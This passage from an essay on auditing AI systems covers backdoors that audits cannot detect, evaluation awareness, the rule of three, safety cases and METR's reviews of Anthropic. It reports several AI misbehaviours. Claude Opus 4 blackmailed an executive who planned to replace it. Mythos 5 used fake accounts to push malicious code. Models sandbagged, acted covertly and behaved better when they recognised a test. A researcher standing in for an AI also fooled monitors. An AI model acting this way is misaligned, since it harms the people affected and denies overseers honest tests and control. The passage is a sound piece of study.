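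Other theoretical work also finds limits to what audits can do. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor whose only source is the company's own audit channel cannot detect false answers that meet the fairness limit. A second source, even an imperfect one, can help, as it did in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) finds that a company with a sufficiently flexible model can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy, and concludes that regulators should have deeper access. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that larger audits and stricter limits reduce, but don't eliminate, a company's room to change its model after the audit.

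### What no inspection can rule out

In theory, even complete access to a model may not let an auditor detect that it has been tampered with. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. A dishonest firm could plant a backdoor in the model, a secret mechanism that lets anyone with the right key get a loan by making tiny changes to an application. On ordinary applications, the model would be as accurate as one without the backdoor.

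Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results. The first is that someone can plant a backdoor in any model of this kind such that no auditor with black-box access and realistic computing power could find even one application on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography.

In the second result, an auditor has the complete model and its training data but still can't tell whether the model contains a backdoor. The result applies only to two fairly simple training methods, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other popular methods. They didn't prove it for the large networks behind today's chatbots.

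Both results imply that when a bank doesn't trust the firm that trained its model, a clean test can't rule out a backdoor, though neither suggests that backdoors are common. The bank can try to make a backdoor harmless without finding it, for instance by adding random noise to each application, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes would be. It could also demand proof that the training followed an agreed procedure, but producing the proof would take the firm considerably more work than the training itself. This method also suits only a firm that just supplies computing power, and is much harder to apply when the bank is paying for the firm's expertise in designing the training.

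### Ways to give access and to check it

The simplest way to give auditors deep access to a model without releasing it is to have them work on the developer's systems. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites in person. An AI developer could host auditors in a secure room, or let them run analyses remotely without being able to copy the model's weights. On-site work is expensive, and nobody has yet built a remote system that is both fully secure and flexible enough for thorough audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that the arrangement should stop the company from watching or influencing the tests, so that it can't prepare for the next ones.

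The auditor in the secure room still has to know that customers are using the same model. One solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes as a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a secret model reached a certain score on a known test.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents ZkAudit, a system in which the developer publishes digital fingerprints of its training data and weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. The developer can then run an auditor's calculation on the data and weights and prove that it ran the calculation correctly, without revealing either. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes early work on using such proofs to confirm that the weights used to serve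 customers are the ones the auditor tested.

The main drawback of these proofs is the computation they require. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the time and memory needed for a proof vary greatly with the model's design and the length of its input. Proving how a developer trained a model is harder still, since training is orders of magnitude more complex than producing an answer, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). A proof is also only as useful as the statement it proves. Proving that a model's weights still match their fingerprint doesn't rule out a backdoor or show that the developer has kept the safety filters switched on.

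Trusted hardware is another way to confirm which model is running. These chips have a sealed area that can verify what software is inside. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer and the auditor load the model, the tests and the data into this area, the chip signs the results, and a public registry lists them. Users can then check that they are using the model the auditor tested.

Auditing a system on sealed hardware requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* adds that the developer would also have to serve customers from sealed hardware, and that the extra computing effectively limits the method to a few critical systems. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations in which such hardware protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that no customers were using.

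Outsiders who test a product without permission are less likely to get special answers, because the company doesn't know who they are. But they need legal protection, since they may be breaching the company's terms of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends "safe harbors" for research and auditing done in good faith, provided the auditors follow established good practice. Without this condition, a safe harbor could also protect people who steal data and call it research. Safe harbors cost little compared with sealed chips, but on their own they give researchers no more access than an ordinary customer has.

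### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can end with "we found no serious problems" even if one auditor spent three weeks submitting questions and the other spent a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. Its cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Cost |
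|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a model, with a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
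| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring system or the hardware, and collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; full access to systems, hardware, premises and staff | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. When the paper appeared in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. At that level, the auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use.

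AAL-4 assumes that the company is trying hard to cheat and has plenty of money to do so. Several independently chosen audit teams would have full access to the company and could inspect its buildings at short notice. The company's computers would keep logs that nobody could alter without leaving traces. Auditors would take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting secret computing or theft. These measures are modelled on arms control, and the paper suggests that the United States and China might one day need such audits to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

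In January, the paper described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, but said that prompt investment might make both possible during 2027. More access may not be enough. Auditors at AAL-2 are already supposed to investigate sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues' auditors failed at this even with white-box access to the models. The levels describe how hard an auditor looked, so until the methods improve, a higher level may add less confidence than its name suggests.

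### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Companies have reasons to refuse deep access. A developer's training methods and weights can be worth billions of dollars, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that financial auditors handle similar secrets under confidentiality agreements, professional rules and the threat of penalties. They add that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests dividing the work so that no single auditor sees everything.

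The security objection is more serious, because the public would also suffer if someone stole a dangerous model. Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers removes the most obvious risk, but someone could still use certain kinds of internal information to reconstruct them. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to contest particular requests before a neutral party. They believe such precautions could make the risk from auditors comparable to risks developers already accept, but nobody has measured this.

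Training data can include personal information, and privacy law may prevent a company from sharing it. Export controls may also bar foreign auditors from seeing some material. To work around these limits, auditors can write their tests using an imitation of the data, and the company then runs the tests on the real data and returns only the results. But auditors may not think to test for something that the imitation lacks.

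A company may also limit access because it worries that an auditor might find something embarrassing or illegal, and secure rooms and confidentiality agreements don't address that worry. *Frontier AI Auditing* borrows a rule from financial auditing for such cases. If a company withholds evidence without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, and an independent body should settle disputes about whether the reason was adequate.

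## From test results to future behaviour

An auditor who has read every document and tested every component still knows only what a system has done so far, but the bank wants to know how its loan program will treat next year's applicants. The third premise of the argument for earned trust is that an audit's evidence supports conclusions about such untested cases, most of which don't exist yet.

### What a clean run of tests rules out

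Suppose the loan program goes badly wrong in a share p of cases, and an auditor who doesn't know p runs n tests. If each test case is drawn independently and at random from the cases the program will handle in use, the chance that none of the tests fails is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The auditor sees no failures. A p of 50% is then almost impossible, whereas a tiny p fits the result easily. By convention, statisticians rule out every p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p that survives solves

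(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If there are no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), because medical studies often report that no patient suffered a particular complication.

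After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. Over 100 million uses, that rate would mean 100,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't distinguish between the two. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in 100 million uses, the auditor would need 300 million clean tests.

Engineers faced this problem with flight software long before chatbots. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered software that was supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would have to run it for three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone could never show that software was this reliable.

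The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, that the grader catches every failure, and that the tests resemble actual use. If the auditor wrote 100 loan applications and reworded each one 30 times, the 3,000 tests are closer to 100 independent ones, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises toward 3%. If the grader notices only half the failures, the ceiling doubles. The third assumption matters most. An applicant who learns that hidden white text fools the program will use the trick every time and may tell others, so a ceiling calculated from ordinary applications doesn't cover that applicant.

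Auditors can extrapolate somewhat beyond their test results. A prompt may get a safe answer in a test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated this chance for each prompt instead of recording only whether the answer was harmful. The highest estimates rose predictably as the researchers added prompts, and they used this trend to predict failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones.

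### The driverless-car record

Driverless cars are a rare case in which researchers have calculated how much evidence a safety claim needs and a company has collected about that much. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND did the calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

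Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has analysed 271 million driverless miles in five cities, up to the end of June 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that the company found 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer causing any injury, which it put at 841 injury crashes avoided. The last two figures imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. With counts this large, chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes would move the 82% by only about three points either way. The comparison may understate Waymo's advantage because, according to Carscoops, about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, while robotaxi companies must report very minor ones.

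The analysis is Waymo's own, but outsiders have reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million Waymo miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The average may hide differences between cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin in its headline. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was more sceptical, because crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

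Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so a driverless fleet with none would only just reach Kalra and Paddock's standard. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, though not necessarily at fault. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Counting that death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. An analyst who excludes it because the Waymo could have done nothing should also exclude deaths in which human drivers were blameless.

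Waymo's record therefore strongly supports the claim that its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads they used. It gives weaker support to a claim about deaths. The record covers many versions of the software, and any claim about a new version or a new city depends on the assumption that the difference doesn't matter.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Suppose that some cars in a fleet with Waymo's record drove into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, without causing a collision or injury. That wouldn't contradict the 82%, because construction closures are rare and hardly affect an average over 271 million miles. But for a claim about closures, n is the number of closures the cars have met. At one closure per 100,000 miles (an invented figure), the record would contain 2,710 closures, and even perfect behaviour would leave a possible failure rate of 0.11%. A count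 of crashes would also miss the imagined mistakes because they caused no collision, which is again the problem of construct validity.

Ordinary decision software can lose more accuracy when its setting changes. The health-records company Epic sells hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't. Random guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but in Michigan the figure was 63%, and the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Some of the difference may come from how each side defined sepsis and when it started timing. Either way, a hospital that relied on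 Epic's figures would have expected a more accurate model than it got.

An auditor can make test results a better guide to future behaviour by stating which conditions the tests covered and by testing rare, dangerous conditions far more often than they occur in practice. The auditor can then estimate a failure rate for each condition and weight it by how common the condition is, but can't do this for conditions they haven't thought of.

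### Updates after the audit

The developer can also change the system. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave two versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether a number was prime. The March version answered 84% correctly and the June version 51%, although customers knew both as GPT-4. An accuracy figure from a March audit would have been far too high by June.

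Even developers' own tests can miss what an update does. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later said that its standard tests had looked good but none measured flattery. In May 2025, someone at xAI changed the written instructions that its chatbot Grok receives before every conversation, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The change needed no retraining, so an auditor who compared the model's weights before and after would have found no difference.

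Tools matter too, because a model that can only write text can do less damage than one with an internet connection. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched on internet access, as was then their normal practice, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The 21% rate applies to this model with these tools and without those safeguards, and customers use a different combination.

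Safeguards can also lapse unintentionally. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse, which the company had not noticed earlier. An audit that counted the filter as working would have been wrong throughout the gap.

One remedy is to rerun the old tests after every change. This takes little effort for a scripted test suite but a lot for red-teaming, so the developer and auditor have to agree in advance which changes are large enough to require new work. The Grok case suggests that even a change of a few sentences can be large enough.

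### Models that can tell a test from real use

Volkswagen had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but a language model may recognise a test without any help from its maker, because tests often look artificial. This ability, called evaluation awareness, breaks the assumption that tests resemble use, since the model can behave differently in each.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. Given one example of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test example as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better on transcripts of AI agents at work than on ordinary chats. Because the models were asked directly, the experiment doesn't show how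 often they consider whether they are being tested when no one asks.

Whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested is the more important question. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. When they asked it to consider first whether the situation was a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusions, and whatever made it suspicious may also have made it cautious.

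Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) came closer to showing a cause in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such thoughts from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. They therefore couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

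The 2026 evidence is less clear. In August, the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that the average effects were small, but that models gave more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning, to users who appeared to work at AI laboratories. Older models sometimes wrote that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that this recognition was no longer visible in newer models, which removes the clue that Schoen and colleagues relied on.

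AISI's hacking test led to a similar disagreement. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. So two expert teams can see the same improvement and not know whether it would last outside the test.

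The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much this weakens a clean result. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining (1 − a) × n tests reveal anything about its behaviour when it thinks nobody is checking, so the ceiling becomes

3 / ((1 − a) × n)

A model that passes 3,000 tests but recognises half of them as tests could still fail up to 0.2% of the time when it believes the situation is real. If it recognises 90%, the figure is 1%, and if it recognises them all, the tests set no upper limit on its failure rate. Auditors can't directly measure the share of tests a model recognises, and counting the times it mentions being tested gives only a minimum. The calculation is pessimistic for a model that behaves the same whether or not it notices a test. It also applies only to clean results, because a model that tries to push malicious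 code during a test has already shown that it can do so and sometimes will.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Records of real use would provide such samples, if the company can share them without breaching its customers' privacy. Steinhardt objected that this kind of sampling doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor who wants to see unobserved behaviour and also anticipate problems will need artificial tests for new dangers and real records to check whether the tests were believable.

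### Proof instead of testing

For some software, people can replace sampling with formal verification. They write down a property in mathematical language and prove that the program has it for every possible input, which no number of passed tests could establish. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues did this in *seL4* (2009) for about 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system. They proved that if the hardware and a few other components work correctly, the code does what its specification describes and nothing else.

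Researchers have also proved some properties of neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined 45 small networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a sharp right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, and they found a counterexample to another property. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked with a much larger network that classifies photographs. For 49% of the test photographs, they could guarantee with very high confidence that no alteration below a certain small size would change the network's correct answer.

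*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum levels of accuracy for 151 tiny models built on the transformer, the design that language models use. These models only picked the largest number from a short list.

No published proof shows that a full-size chatbot will never help a user build a weapon. Proofs get harder as networks grow, but a faster proof method wouldn't be enough, because nobody has defined "helps build a weapon" as a mathematical property of text. The same sentence about fertiliser can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another.

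*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes to work around this by proving that a system is safe relative to a mathematical model of the world and a precise statement of what counts as harm. The proof would be only as reliable as that model, and someone would have to check the model by observation, which again leaves some cases untested. A more modest option is to verify the ordinary software around a neural network. The bank could prove that its loan program cannot pay out more than £20,000 without staff approval, whatever the language model recommends. An auditor could rely on that proof completely, but it wouldn't show that the recommendations were fair.

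### METR's review of Anthropic

Neither proof nor sampling can settle whether a frontier model is safe, so auditors have begun to judge whole arguments. The best recent example is a review of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. This assessment mainly covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

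Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this conclusion with eight claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skill to do harm unnoticed. In claims 2 to 4, Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, thinks that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations. Claims 5 and 6 are that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway, though Anthropic calls this only "somewhat likely" if a model is secretly misaligned in all situations. Claims 7 and 8 are that the company has considered the right dangers, and that there is little risk that someone deliberately built misalignment into a model. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, including that evaluation awareness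 may be more common than it believes.

Two months later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument. The reviewers had read nothing except Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions.

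Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they believed this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

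An earlier experiment helps explain why predictions of future behaviour depend so heavily on a model's capabilities. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. According to METR's June 2026 progress report, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have raised the alarm almost immediately. Current models do much of their planning in writing that monitors can read, so METR concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for them. That protection would weaken if models gained the ability to plan without writing anything down.

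METR has previously agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting its reasons. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a claim that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR agreed, but only because of later evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A reader told only that METR agreed would not have known that Anthropic had failed to support its claim.

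The value of such agreement also depends on how much access the reviewers had. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", but Jurkovic and colleagues had started too early to benefit. METR had much more non-public data when it reviewed another part of the same August report, on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

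### Safety cases

Arguments like Anthropic's derive from the safety case, which engineers have long used for oil rigs, railways and nuclear plants. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began to require one for every offshore oil platform after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the case, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

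*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a risk report from a safety case. It estimated that the risk was very low but not negligible, and a risk report can give a high estimate without having failed. Both kinds of document set out claims that an auditor can challenge one at a time.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make about an AI system into four kinds. Anthropic's report uses three of them.

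| Argument | Meaning | In Anthropic's report | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system can't cause a catastrophe | Claim 1 | A more capable model, or better tools |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it | Claims 5 and 6 | A way around the safeguards, or a lapse in them |
| Trustworthiness | It could, but wouldn't | Claims 2 to 4 | New training, or signs that tests missed something |
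| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe | Not among the eight claims, though Claude reviewed the assessment | Evidence that the advisers are wrong or biased |

In these terms, METR accepted the argument from inability and doubted the other two. Its agreement may not last, because an argument from inability fails once a model becomes capable enough, and developers are trying to make their models more capable.

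Auditors also need to be careful when combining arguments. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is secretly misaligned and a 40% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 2%. But a model that can hide its aims from testers may also be good at hiding its actions from monitors. If the safeguards would fail 90% of the time against such a model, the chance rises to 4.5%. An auditor should therefore check whether the same weakness could undermine several claims.

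Safety cases can become the kind of ritual that Michael Power described. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people who prepared it had wrongly inferred that the aircraft was safe from its clean record over decades of flying, and they treated the document as paperwork to confirm this.

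Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI is ready for this sort of auditing. Companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score may mean only that training taught the model to game the test. The best reply is that METR's review was useful without settled methods because it identified the weak parts of the argument. But the review was an expert judgement, and other experts might have judged differently.

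### What an audit opinion should state

The rule of three, the updates and METR's reviews all suggest that an audit opinion should state its scope, level of confidence and expiry date rather than just "passed".

An audit's scope covers the system's version, its tools and safeguards, and the conditions of use. It can extend to later models if the auditor specifies which ones. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic argued its 2025 assessment also applied to future models within a specified range. This saves work, but someone still has to check that each new model falls within the range.

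An auditor can express confidence as a number when the evidence comes from random tests. For an argument like Anthropic's, confidence will usually be a judgement, and the auditor should then say which claims the conclusion depends on most, as Jurkovic and colleagues did. Otherwise readers can't tell when the auditor's agreement with the argument depends on the models' present limits.

Dates are important because these systems change quickly. Jurkovic and colleagues published 97 days after July 15, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model, Opus 5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it gives its exact window, February 16 to March 16. METR also considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than one check when a model is released. Periodic assessments would cover models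 a company uses internally and never releases.

An audit result can expire on a fixed date or after an event, such as the release of a more capable model. A fixed date is easy for customers to check but may come too late. An event follows the actual risk more closely, but the company usually knows about it first and has a reason to call the change minor. Using whichever comes first costs more because audits are repeated more often, but it reduces the time customers spend relying on an outdated result.

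An opinion on the bank's loan program might then read as follows. On 3,000 independent applications drawn at random from those the bank received in 2026, version 4.2 with the instructions of October 1 made no decision that two lending officers judged indefensible. Its rate of such decisions on similar applications is therefore below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The opinion doesn't cover applicants who try to deceive the program, and it lapses on April 1, 2027, or earlier if the bank changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

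## Whether the auditor can be trusted

A dishonest auditor could sign the opinion on the bank's loan program without running any of the 3,000 tests, and the bank's customers would have no way to tell. The fourth premise of the argument for earned trust is that the auditor is competent and reports honestly. But the company under audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and sets the limits of the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they selected. Government institutes and unpaid outsiders also test AI systems, so "entirely" is too strong, but this arrangement is usual.

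### The auditor's incentives

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in the hiring tool and expects that an honest report will cost it $200,000 in future profit from the developer. A false report avoids that loss but risks a penalty. If the auditor cares only about money, lying pays whenever

V > q × F

where V is the profit an honest report would lose, q is the chance that someone detects a false report, and F is the penalty. If only 1% of false reports come to light, the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter the auditor. If a second auditor re-checks 20% of reports and catches every false one, $1 million is enough. And if somebody other than the developer assigns the auditors, V is close to zero and a modest penalty will do.

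Many auditors who go wrong probably never weigh the penalty for lying. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. Such an auditor interprets ambiguous evidence in the client's favour without noticing, so a penalty for lying has little effect. A developer can also get a favourable report from an honest auditor by narrowing the audit's scope. Desai adds the case of a firm assessing safety controls it helped to design.

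### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence about this conflict of interest comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting plants to hire auditors, who measure emissions on three visits a year and report to the state's pollution board. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

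*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants in two industrial regions. The board let the researchers change the audit system for some of the plants. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
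| Payment | The plant negotiated a price and paid | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Near the end, the colleges also took unannounced readings at some plants under the old system, which showed how honest the auditors there had been. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but according to Duflo and colleagues, the true figure was 59%. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, 56% of the plants that passed (52 of every 93) were over the limit. The board therefore learned almost nothing from a pass, which lowered the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56%.

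Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came mostly from the new system rather than from better auditors joining it.

The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and it was clear for water pollution but not for air. The average reduction also depends on a few plants with extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped those readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose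 by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Their evidence on the separate effects comes from two comparisons that weren't randomised. Auditors' pollution readings jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system too. Each change also plausibly depends on the others. An auditor on a fixed fee could skip the measurements or take a bribe if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks alone wouldn't stop a reputation for leniency from attracting clients.

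Gujarat adopted the reforms across the state in 2015. Software now assigns each plant an auditor at random, so neither the plant nor the board can choose one. The plant pays the auditor a fixed price.

### How far this carries over to AI

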